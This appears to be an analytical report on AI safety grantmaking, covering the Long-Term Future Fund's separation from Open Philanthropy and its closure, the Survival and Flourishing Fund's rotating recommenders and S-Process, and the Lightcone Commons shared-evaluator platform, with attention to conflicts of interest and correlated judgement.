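The Long-Term Future Fund had used its whole match by late December. The Infrastructure Fund, which had depended more on Open Philanthropy, found fewer other supporters. Tom (2024) reported in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* that about $2 million of its match was still available with three weeks to go. The fund's total income from donations and matching over roughly nine months was $3.2 million (Zhang, 2024), less than the match alone would have provided if donors had used all of it.

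The match did not make the Long-Term Future Fund less reliant on Open Philanthropy's money, at least at first. Two thirds of every matched sum came from Open Philanthropy, compared with 40% of donations in 2022, although other donors now decided how much Open Philanthropy gave. Open Philanthropy was also to be the first funder of a programme EA Funds was planning to attract people into information security. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records that Open Philanthropy recommended another $5,026,513 for the two funds in December 2023, some of it for operating costs. Much of this was probably the match, which had reached $4.8 million across the two funds that month.

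### Did the separation bring in different opinions?

A reader asked Parikh how EA Funds would ensure the change led to more diverse perspectives. Parikh answered that there were no explicit plans to do this. The reader objected that the announcement listed diversity as the first benefit, and Parikh agreed that the objection was fair and withdrew the line.

Parikh committed to little more in the rest of the reply, which EA Funds left in place. Parikh did not intend to work against Open Philanthropy's perspective, though the funds would sometimes decide differently. The main aim was to find the most cost-effective grants according to each fund's own worldview. Parikh said the managers already disagreed about which approaches to AI safety research were promising. Parikh would consider worldviews when hiring, but was mostly looking for grantmaking skill and sound reasoning.

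Parikh and Zhang also acknowledged this in their appeal. In a footnote on the chairs' departure, they told readers not to expect "substantive world view shifts", only a slightly lower chance of sharing Open Philanthropy's errors. In the formula for the effective number of judges, that means a small fall in *r*, the correlation between errors. This seems about right, because the separation removed a person and a reporting line, but the remaining managers had chosen to defer to Open Philanthropy for their own reasons.

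The plan also left room for new dual roles. EA Funds said only that it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and that this wasn't a strong commitment. When one reader welcomed an end to all overlap, another pointed out that the plan covered only chairs, so an ordinary manager could still hold both jobs. Restricting the chair was the most useful step because the chair checked most decisions, but a manager who evaluated an application alone still had a lot of power over it.

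### What a conflict-of-interest policy could do

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund published a draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* for comment, to supplement the Centre's narrower rules on financial and professional ties. The managers expected to give a significant fraction of their grants to people they already knew, so they proposed to require disclosure often but recusal only rarely.

The draft required managers to recuse themselves from applications by a partner or close relative. Recusal was optional if a manager shared a home with the applicant, was a close friend (defined as spending something like four hours a month together), or had a joint project with them worth at least $10,000 or 50 hours of work. Sharing a home called for public disclosure if the fund made the grant. Managers did not have to disclose ordinary friendships.

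One provision required managers to disclose when they were also evaluating an applicant for an unrelated job or grant, but still let them vote. Under this rule, managers who later also worked for Open Philanthropy could evaluate the same person for both funders, as long as they disclosed it.

Some readers thought the draft far too lax. One argued that managers should always recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. Another saw no downside to recusal, since the remaining managers could still vote for the grant and the recused manager could still share what they knew.

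The draft's author replied that, in practice, often only one manager understood a field well enough to judge an application, and that person was also the most likely to know the applicant. Once recused, that manager stopped arguing for the grant, and the fund usually didn't make it. Strict rules would also penalize researchers for getting to know grantmakers. The author preferred to disclose conflicts, examine those grants more closely and let donors complain. The author also cited Open Philanthropy, which had stopped disclosing most of its conflicts because of the burden. The critic answered that Open Philanthropy was accountable to a very different type of donor and made most of its grants outside the effective altruism community, where staff were less likely to know the applicants.

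The critics later got much of what they wanted. An internal policy that Vollmer posted in reply to a question about the 2021 appointments made recusal the default for close friendships, close working relationships and shared homes. Recused managers could still supply information, as the critics had suggested. The policy gave donors stronger protection against favouritism, but in return managers no longer had to disclose conflicts publicly, which made favouritism harder for donors to detect.

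If recusal left nobody able to judge an application, the fund would consider forwarding it to another good grantmaker. Where that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation. Both provisions are sensible, but forwarding an application helps only if the other grantmaker would judge it differently, and in such a small field the obvious person to ask may be a former colleague.

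Both versions concern a manager's ties to applicants. They could stop Bergal from voting on a friend's project, but the fund's practice of matching Open Philanthropy's bar would not have counted as a conflict, because it favoured no particular applicant. The closest either version came to addressing shared beliefs was a request in the 2020 draft that managers consider disclosing a history of conflict with an applicant's group. Such disclosure might reveal a manager's hostility to a rival school of research, but not a belief that every manager held.

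### Why the fund closed

The separation did not produce a large independent funder. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out about $12 million in 2022, but by Manifund's count it moved only $1.2 million in 2025. When it closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left, about three times what it had moved in 2025, so by then a lack of money can't have been its main constraint.

EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism in mid-2025, and its new director wanted every fund to have full-time leadership. The Long-Term Future Fund's existing managers were part-time by design, but in April 2026 EA Funds was hiring a full-time head who would write a new strategy and, by default, rename the fund.

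In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh gave several reasons for leaving. Other funders were now making many grants in areas that had few funders in 2017, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Grants to individuals and companies, or for work close to politics, had also caused the Centre legal and reputational difficulties, and Parikh had increasingly been considering only what the Centre could comfortably handle. Parikh thought this trade was reasonable for the Centre but didn't want to keep making it.

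The fund's managers spent 2023 trying to rely less on Open Philanthropy. In 2026, Parikh described how their host organisation had also narrowed their choices, without sharing any opinions about AI with them. Having similar lawyers can lead funders to turn down the same unusual projects.

### Where its managers and money went

Parikh said the managers hadn't passed on the fund's name because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team using the name would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned. If so, any other funder those people worked for would have drawn on the same judgement.

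Several of them planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh was already managing, seems to have come out of a 2023 plan for an AI-only programme for donors who worried about AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism. It was also one of the funders in Lightcone Commons' first round, so some of the same people could influence two pools of money in that round.

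The managers kept control of about three quarters of the remaining balance, or $2.8 million. They planned to spend some of it on existing applicants and most of it through Lightcone Commons. Habryka and Parikh were both taking part, so Habryka was one of the managers deciding where the fund's money went and also ran the platform that would receive most of it. Lightcone Infrastructure waived its usual fees of 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, which would have come to $140,000 on the full amount. A reader replied that fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

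The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on the same day. It took over the old fund's role of making small early grants, typically below $150,000, that anyone can apply for. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reported that the fund's head, Lowe Lundin, works full-time and previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. The new fund is therefore also linked to another funder, though Astralis played no part in the earlier arrangements with Open Philanthropy. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

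Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities and funds to donors, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund for its recommendations since evaluating it in 2023. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* concluded that this evaluation could not be carried over to a new team with a different scope.

After the closure, most of the managers' assessment of applications moved elsewhere, and Lundin's appointment added a new assessor. An applicant whom the old managers had rejected could now apply to the Transformative AI Fund and be assessed by someone new. At Lightcone Commons, the applicant might be assessed by the old managers again, because the Long-Term Future Fund had sent it almost all of the applications that applicants agreed to share.

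The managers gave up a pool of money that donors had already entrusted to them, which they could use to fund a project that no large donor liked, within the limits of what the Centre would process. Once they have spent the balance, Habryka and Parikh will have to persuade a funder to follow the recommendations they make on Lightcone Commons, whose first-round funders included Tallinn and Moskovitz. They may judge projects as independently as before, but they will depend more on the field's largest donors to act on their recommendations.

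## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: rotating recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund picks a new group of recommenders for every round, whereas some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers stayed for most of a decade. It tells groups reapplying in 2026 that they will probably face "different people who may have different opinions". If so, a rejection there should matter less than one from a fund with permanent staff. But rotation achieves little if the fund keeps inviting people who think alike, or if most of the money follows a few people's recommendations.

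It also covers only part of the fund's giving. The Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's home page lists about $152 million in gifts and grants from 2019 to 2025, including $41 million in 2024. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists only $24 million from the two application rounds in 2024. Some of the other $17 million probably came from the Initiative Committee, which the fund set up that year to make grants without waiting for applications.

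### From an application to a grant

Nearly every application needs a Speculation Grant before recommenders evaluate it. One of the fund's Speculators, who are chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund, can approve this grant. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had received one. Recommenders can also add an application themselves, but they rarely do.

The fund later deducts the Speculation Grant from the recommenders' award. If the Speculation Grant was larger, the applicant keeps it and gets nothing more. The two groups can disagree a lot. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University had already received $480,000 from Speculators when the recommenders settled on $32,000.

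Recommenders skim all the applications and study some closely. For each applicant they think worth funding, they draw a curve showing how much each further dollar would be worth. The curve usually falls, because a group spends its first $100,000 on what it needs most. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn, it gives the recommender's next dollars to the applicant for whom that person's curves show the highest value, given what the applicants have already received.

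Suppose that recommender A has $200,000 to give, recommender B has $100,000, and they assign these values to two groups:

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A's value for group X | 10 | 6 |
| A's value for group Y | 5 | 3 |
| B's value for group X | 9 | 5 |
| B's value for group Y | 6 | 4 |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to X. B would have done the same, but B values X's next $100,000 at only 5, so B funds Y. A then gives X another $100,000. The results show that A gave X $200,000 and B gave X nothing, although B also thought X's first $100,000 was the best available use of money.

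These first results are provisional. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained in its announcement for the second half of 2023 that recommenders then discuss their evaluations, using approval voting to decide which topics to take up first. They can keep revising their curves until the end of the last meeting. Discussion lets someone who knows an applicant correct the others' mistakes, but it can also spread that person's own mistakes to the group. Twelve people who have talked for weeks are therefore likely to have more correlated errors than twelve who never met.

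Tallinn also draws curves, but his show how much he values each further dollar that a recommender has to allocate. These curves determine the recommenders' budgets, which nobody knows until the end. Tallinn can then adjust the final amounts or make grants that the process didn't endorse. In 2023 the recommenders' figure for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was $223,000, but Tallinn had already decided independently to give it $1 million. Tegmark is also president of the round's other funder, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn helped to found.

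The procedure is designed to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. In this respect, a round works more like twelve small funders than a committee that averages its members' scores. An applicant fails only if nobody with a budget ranks it highly enough.

### Who the recommenders were

Six people served as recommenders in the second half of 2023. The fund used twelve in 2024 and twelve in 2025, with six on a Main Track and three each on a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. The Freedom Track is meant for work against concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track for uses of AI that empower the disempowered. The names for 2024 come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

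| Recommender | 2024 | 2025 | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | Main | | Writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs its grant programme |
| Benjamin Todd | Main | | Co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation |
| Deger Turan | Main | | Chief executive of Metaculus, a forecasting site |
| Malo Bourgon | | Main | Chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
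| Nate Soares | | Main | President of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Nathan Labenz | | Main | Hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | | Main | Researcher at the University of Cambridge |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Freedom | Freedom | Writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase |
| Nell Watson | Freedom | Freedom | AI ethics researcher |
| Irene Solaiman | Fairness | Fairness | Policy lead at the AI company Hugging Face |
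| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | | Fairness | Philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bálint Gyevnár | | Fairness | Researcher at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Anonymous | 6 people | 3 people | |

None of the named recommenders had a main job at another AI safety funder, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund has had a chair from Open Philanthropy. Several recommenders had ties to grantees. Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme at Cambridge received $280,000 the year before Ó hÉigeartaigh became a recommender, and Metaculus received $750,000 the year after Turan served. The people who judge applications and the people who submit them therefore come from much the same circle, though this doesn't suggest any impropriety.

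At least three of the twelve recommenders from 2024 returned in 2025, and anonymous members may have returned too. The three known to have returned all sat on the small specialised tracks, which mattered because of how much money one of those tracks controlled.

| | Recommenders | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 | Per person, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
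| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean | none | $1.69M | $3.58M | |

The fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025. The track recommended almost $14 million, or 41% of the total, up from 17% the year before. Two of its three members, Mowshowitz and Watson, had served in 2024, so the track that gained the most influence had mostly returning members, even though most of the named recommenders changed. On average, a Freedom Track member directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness Track member. The money may have been split unevenly within the tracks, but the fund doesn't publish individual budgets.

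The track names are a poor guide to what the money was for, because recommenders often funded applications outside their own track. Applications that targeted neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million, more than the Main Track's budget.

Tallinn's influence also limits how much rotation can change. The fund draws up its list of candidates with its funders, and Mowshowitz writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that recommenders judge how worthwhile a donation would be according to Tallinn's charitable goals. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classed 86% of that year's money as going to AI. In Haas's terms, Tallinn supplies the practical aim and many of the values, so the recommenders disagree mainly about which work helps.

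For 2026 the fund tried to widen this range with separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each was to have $2 million to $4 million and its own recommenders with relevant expertise. The AI grants stayed in the main round.

### Did the 2025 recommenders agree?

The ten largest recipients took $13 million of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025.

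| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
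| RAND's technology and security centre | $274,000 | $749,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $286,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $402,000 |

The Fairness Track gave nothing to eight of the ten, but this may not mean its members thought little of those groups. As in the example with A and B, other recommenders may have already given a group all it could use well. The Fairness Track also had only $1.8 million, and matching the Main Track's grant to AI Futures Project and adding one medium-sized grant would have used all of it. And recommenders didn't have to evaluate everything, so perhaps none of the three looked closely at SecureDNA, which works on screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

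The uneven grants from the other two tracks are more informative. The Main and Freedom Tracks had almost the same amount to give, so if their members had drawn identical curves, taking turns in small steps would have split each large grant roughly in half. Palisade Research's grants fit that pattern, with $477,000 from one track and $441,000 from the other. But the Freedom Track gave PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme, 83 times as much as the Main Track did, and the Main Track gave Lightcone Infrastructure 48 times as much as the Freedom Track did. The recommenders' curves must have differed a lot, although some of the difference may reflect who had time to study which application.

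Small grants count in a comparison of which projects each track funded at all. The fund's list has 88 entries. The Main Track gave something to 60 of them, the Freedom Track to 71 and the Fairness Track to 21. About 120 proposals were in the round, so two tracks choosing at random would have shared this many:

| Tracks | Shared by chance | Actually shared |
|---|---|---|
| Main and Freedom | 35.5 | 46 |
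| Freedom and Fairness | 12.4 | 15 |
| Main and Fairness | 10.5 | 12 |

The Main and Freedom Tracks overlapped about 30% more than chance would predict. The Fairness Track overlapped with each of them only a little more than chance would predict. This agreement is modest for people who read the same applications, had access to one another's opinions and worked towards one donor's goals. Taking turns tends to reduce overlap, so the twelve recommenders probably agreed more than these counts suggest, but they don't appear to have shared a single list.

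The fund also simulates a thirteenth participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the equally weighted average of the other twelve's. It gave 42% of its $3.58 million to FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center. The Main and Freedom Tracks had given the first two very little. This suggests that many recommenders valued these groups moderately but few put them first. Such applicants do badly when each recommender funds personal favourites, and the Synthetic Mean partly makes up for this.

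Recommenders can also publicly disendorse a grant. In 2025 they disendorsed two of the 88 entries, Zig Zag Technology and Ovelle Bio, the latter by at least two recommenders. In 2024 they disendorsed only the Charter Cities Institute. Recommenders may dislike many other grants but not want to embarrass the recipients, so the low number is weak evidence of how much they agreed in private.

The results changed from year to year, as one would expect if rotation mattered. Only Palisade Research and Tarbell were among the ten largest recipients in both 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety's funding fell from $1,146,000 to $289,000, while the AI Policy Institute's rose from $142,000 to $1,635,000. The new recommenders may explain some of the change, but not necessarily all of it, because groups also ask for different amounts each year and Tallinn's curves changed at the same time.

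### When recommenders lead a grantee

Bourgon and Soares run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. In the year both sat on the Main Track, the institute's award rose from $54,000 to $1,607,000, but only $46,000 of this came from the Main Track. The other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track, where neither of them sat.

This makes the most direct kind of self-dealing unlikely. If Bourgon and Soares had spent their own budgets on their own institute, the money would appear in the Main Track's column. But the figures don't show that they stayed out of the decision. The 2025 announcement includes no recusal rule and doesn't identify who funded what within a track. The $46,000 may have come entirely from the four other Main Track members, or Bourgon and Soares may have been free to give more but seen no need to because the Freedom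 Track was already funding the institute. They could also have influenced the Freedom Track's members in discussion, since the S-Process lets recommenders and funders talk freely outside it.

Most of the award also depended on other donors deciding to support the institute. All but $215,000 was a matching pledge, under which Tallinn would add a dollar for each dollar the institute raised elsewhere by the end of 2025. Matching pledges made up 28% of all the money recommended that year, and applicants who accepted them got a boost in the algorithm because of the outside money they would bring in.

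A smaller grant of $593,000 went to the Eisenstat Research Program, with $251,000 of it from the Main Track. The institute is the receiving charity for half of that grant. A charity that receives money on a project's behalf may keep little or none of it, so the institute's interest is weaker than it would be in a direct award. But a recusal rule that covered only a recommender's own employer might miss it.

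Mowshowitz had a similar tie in 2024, when the Freedom Track gave $33,000 to the Balsa Policy Institute, which mainly works to reform the Jones Act, an American shipping law. In *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz 2026), Balsa's director, Jennifer Chen, writes that Mowshowitz helped it with advice and fundraising, and that it typically brings in about $100,000 a year. The grant was therefore about a third of Balsa's usual annual income, but a trivial amount for the fund. The Main Track, the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean gave Balsa nothing. It isn't public whether the money came from Mowshowitz or from one of the two other Freedom Track members.

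Recommenders could answer most of these questions by publishing their own curves, which the fund allows as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of anonymous colleagues. If the three Freedom Track members did so, outsiders could see who wanted to fund the institute and whether that person's curve rose after the discussions.

Recusal wouldn't stop two colleagues from judging everyone else's applications alike. Suppose that the errors of any two recommenders have a correlation of 0.2, except that those of two colleagues have a correlation of 0.8. The average correlation on a panel of six is then 0.24, which lowers the effective number of judges from 3 to 2.7. A panel of three loses proportionally more, going from 2.1 to 1.7. The smaller panel may be closer to the 2025 Fairness Track, where Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár worked at the same university and had recently written a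 paper together. These correlations are made up, but they suggest that seating two like-minded people does more harm on the small tracks.

### Two recommenders on the process

Mowshowitz first served in 2021 and was already a critic of effective altruism. By Mowshowitz's account, most of that round's money went to organisations that openly identified with the movement. Mowshowitz worried that the movement's institutions were becoming political and biased towards insiders, and that people were learning to satisfy its measures of success instead of doing the work. Mowshowitz particularly criticised applicants who planned to persuade other people to give money later, suspecting that they were mainly seeking money and power.

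Mowshowitz also thought the fund was in many ways unusually virtuous in how it carried out this flawed approach. The complaint was mostly about what applicants had learned to offer, which new recommenders can do little to change if the same kinds of applicants keep coming. By 2024 Mowshowitz was more hopeful and saw many great opportunities, but recalled few in 2021.

In July 2026 a first-time member of that year's Main Track published a much more practical criticism, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, which the author thought was far too little. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each from 0 to 4. The applications were so long that the author didn't think they had read a single one in full, and many recommenders relied on AI summaries.

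The author thought several recommenders were predictably bad choices and that many lacked experience or misunderstood the curves they were drawing. One capable recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and that person changed some of them after the author objected. The example shows that discussion can correct mistakes, but also that one persuasive member can influence how another allocates money.

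The author further complained that nobody follows an applicant from one year to the next, that recommenders don't normally see what professional grantmakers know about it, and that they pay too little attention to whether Good Ventures would fund the group anyway. These problems come from rotation itself. A permanent program officer remembers that a group missed its targets two years ago, while a new recommender has to find this out or decide without knowing it.

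Recommenders are more independent when they don't know other funders' opinions. Seeing Coefficient's notes might improve their average grant but make the fund less useful to a group that Coefficient had misjudged. The fund could get much of the benefit at lower risk by giving recommenders facts, such as a group's remaining budget or whether it finished earlier projects, but not other funders' opinions.

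Lack of time may also help insiders, because recommenders who can't read an application properly have to rely on what they already know about the applicant. The fund also lets recommenders encourage organisations to apply, which brings in good projects but gives an advantage to groups that know a recommender.

Another recommender from the same round endorsed the whole post, and added that the fund had asked them to wait until September before writing about their greatest concern. Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the organisation that handles the fund's operations, replied with corrections. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and the software let them divide up the rest. A bug that made skimming impossible had affected three proposals, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. Speculators had approved more than $8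 million in April and May, so some applicants didn't have to wait five months for money. Ethan also defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more careless applications and take attention away from serious ones.

The reply answers several of the complaints about software and workload, but it doesn't address the choice of recommenders or their lack of information about applicants, which matter more for the quality of the judgements. Even the critic thought the grants were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. The critic also credited the S-Process with letting people with different perspectives each fund what they thought best.

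### Other funders inside the rounds

The fund sometimes gives money to other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) mentions an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million, when the Long-Term Future Fund expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year. The Long-Term Future Fund received another $564,000 in the second half of 2023. In 2024 the Main Track recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund. With these grants, recommenders who served for one round let people with permanent positions elsewhere decide how to spend the money. None of these funders is on the 2025 list.

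In 2023 Habryka's Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, with different recommenders. Tallinn was the largest donor to both. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund entered them into its own process to avoid giving applicants too much. Two separate panels therefore assessed anyone who applied to both, but success with Lightspeed reduced what an applicant could expect from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

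The recommenders' opinions also reach donors who take no part in a round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) suggests grants beyond those Tallinn was willing to fund, based on the curves the recommenders had already drawn.

When two donors take part, each draws their own curves over the same recommenders. In the second half of 2023 the Future of Life Institute funded only four groups. It gave $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, compared with a recommended $60,000 from Tallinn, and $365,000 to The Future Society, compared with a recommended $11,000 from him. Two donors can evidently use the same recommenders and make very different grants, although here too the second donor had less reason to give to groups the first was funding.

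The 2026 main round did this on a larger scale. The fund had announced it with Tallinn as the only funder and estimated $14 million to $28 million across the three tracks. After Moskovitz joined, the recommendations came to more than twice the top of that range. A group that the 2026 recommenders overlooked had probably lost its chance with both of the field's top two donors in that round.

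## Lightcone Commons: several funders using the same evaluators

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, Tallinn and Moskovitz used the same panel of recommenders. Lightcone Commons opens a similar arrangement to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year, and its evaluators can stay on from round to round. A donor can follow one evaluator, divide money among several, or choose projects directly. Oliver Habryka launched the platform in July 2026 and plans a round every three months.

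### Habryka's earlier funds and Lightspeed Grants

Habryka, quoted by Mowshowitz at the launch, reported having already helped distribute more than $150 million through Lightspeed Grants, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka's team had also helped build the software for the S-Process.

Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka ran in 2023, was the predecessor of the new platform. About five evaluators judged some 600 applications for a total of around $150 million. Donors could read the applications themselves, follow an evaluator or use their own evaluator, much as they can now. Lightspeed also offered faster grants, which Speculators from the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded from their existing budgets.

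Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund included that amount in the $21.29 million it announced for its own round, so adding the two programmes' totals counts the money twice.

Habryka wrote at the time that $15 million to $20 million of the applications met the bar Habryka had used in earlier rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and at the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka thus applied the same standard at three separately named funders, though the four other evaluators may have used different ones.

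### The first round's donors

Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, gave a tentative list of donors, who could still join or withdraw.

| Donor | Tentative amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Anonymous donor | at least $3M |
| Another anonymous donor | at least $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2M |
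| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These sums total about $24.3 million, of which Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply 62%. Another $4 million would come from two funds that Caleb Parikh led. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

Tallinn's gift was conditional on at least $10 million from the other donors, who had together offered about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, they would have offered about $9.3 million, so Moskovitz's withdrawal could have cost the round Tallinn's money as well, unless the anonymous donors gave more than their minimum.

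The platform also lets donors react to each other at the end of a round. If one donor changes a budget or a ranking, all the others can change theirs, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own grants. If donors keep changing their choices in response to each other without settling, Habryka will try to arrange a compromise or, as a last resort, remove a donor.

### How two donors can share one judgement

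Each donor and evaluator submits a funding order, a ranked plan for spending their money. When several of them want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If donor A has $10 million, donor B has $5 million, and both want a project to receive $300,000, A pays $200,000 and B pays $100,000. If B wanted the project to receive $450,000, they would split the first $300,000 in the same way and B would pay the other $150,000 alone.

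Donors can also put evaluators in their funding orders. Now suppose that A and B never read the application, and both delegate their whole budgets to an evaluator, Alice, who thinks the project should get $300,000.

| | A pays | B pays | People who judged the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each read the application | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 |
| A and B both follow Alice | $200,000 | $100,000 | 1 |

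The payments are identical, so a list of grants would show two donors in either case. If Alice has overlooked a flaw, both donors make the same mistake, and if she later loses interest, the project may lose both of them. The second donor therefore gives the project very little protection against the first changing their mind.

A and B have still each made only one judgement, which is about Alice. If they chose her independently, that is some evidence that she is a good evaluator, but it adds nothing to what she knows about the project. Most donors will probably follow more than one person. The software lets them fund Alice's choices until the next ones are only as good as Bob's, and then fund both.

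Evaluators also split costs. If Alice and Bob have equal budgets and both want a project to have $300,000, each contributes $150,000 and can spend the rest on their next choices. The project receives $300,000 whether one evaluator or five support it, so the size of a grant doesn't show how many evaluators supported it.

An evaluator could try to exploit this by leaving a popular project out of their funding order and letting others pay for it. Mowshowitz acknowledged that people can game the system somewhat, but thought it would be obvious if they did.

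### Who agreed to evaluate

The launch post named eight people who had agreed, one of them only for later rounds. By November the number had grown to fifteen.

| Evaluator | Positions at funders | Organisation or project that might seek money |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender in four rounds | Balsa Research |
| Nate Soares | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender in 2025 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (president) |
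| Eliezer Yudkowsky | | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (co-founder) |
| Yafah Edelman | | Epoch AI (chief strategy officer) |
| Caleb Parikh | Managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund; former head of the Long-Term Future Fund; adviser to the Transformative AI Fund | AI Risk Mitigation Fund |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | | A podcast |
| Oliver Habryka | The four bodies named above | Lightcone Infrastructure (chief executive) |
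| Katja Grace, from a later round | | AI Impacts (lead researcher) |

Several of the organisations in the last column have looked for money elsewhere, though being listed there doesn't mean that an organisation applied in the first round. Manifund has hosted a funding request from Habryka for LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects, and has also listed Van Nostrand's podcast. Balsa, the policy group that Mowshowitz helps, is trying to raise $650,000. Mowshowitz published its appeal on 1 December 2026 in a post that also gave advice on Lightcone Commons and on where to give.

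The seven first-round evaluators on the list included two pairs of colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares come from the same institute. Habryka and Parikh managed the Long-Term Future Fund together, and both helped write Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' report on 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Using the same invented correlations as earlier (0.8 between colleagues and 0.2 otherwise), two such pairs reduce a panel of seven from 3.2 effective judges to 2.75.

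Mowshowitz is an evaluator both on this panel and in the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He could have evaluated the same group twice if it applied to both within a few months, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the donors each time.

Habryka separately listed ten people the platform's organizers hoped to recruit, and stressed that none had agreed to take part or endorsed the process. They included Ajeya Cotra, a former program director at Coefficient Giving; Scott Alexander, who had been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund; Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind; the journalist Kelsey Piper; and Ben Hoskin, who runs a hedge fund and has reviewed AI charities. Most of the ten already worked on AI safety or wrote about it. Recruiting them would have brought in people from other employers, but probably few new perspectives on the field.

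### What could make evaluators agree

Evaluators all choose from much the same pool of applications. The platform imported some at launch and receives others through partner programmes. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications to that fund, which Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round. Applicants don't have to write the same thing twice, but a badly written application can hurt them with several funders at once. Evaluators can also recommend groups that never applied, which helps groups they happen to know about.

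Before evaluators see an application, Lightcone's staff screen it and give it several ratings of one to five stars. Evaluators don't have to read everything, so many of them will presumably use the stars to decide which applications to read. If staff underrate an unusual project, it may never get a proper reading from anyone, even if the evaluators would have disagreed about it. One reader of the launch post asked whether the staff's criteria would significantly direct the money. The screening seems to merit more concern than the discussions between evaluators, because a screening mistake can affect all of them before they have formed an opinion.

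By default, every donor and evaluator can see everyone's funding order. This exposes bad reasoning to criticism, but evaluators who are unsure about a project can also follow whoever seems most confident. In later rounds, evaluators will be able to read earlier comments on returning applicants. This gives the platform a continuity that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rotating panels lack, but a mistaken comment could also affect an applicant's chances for years.

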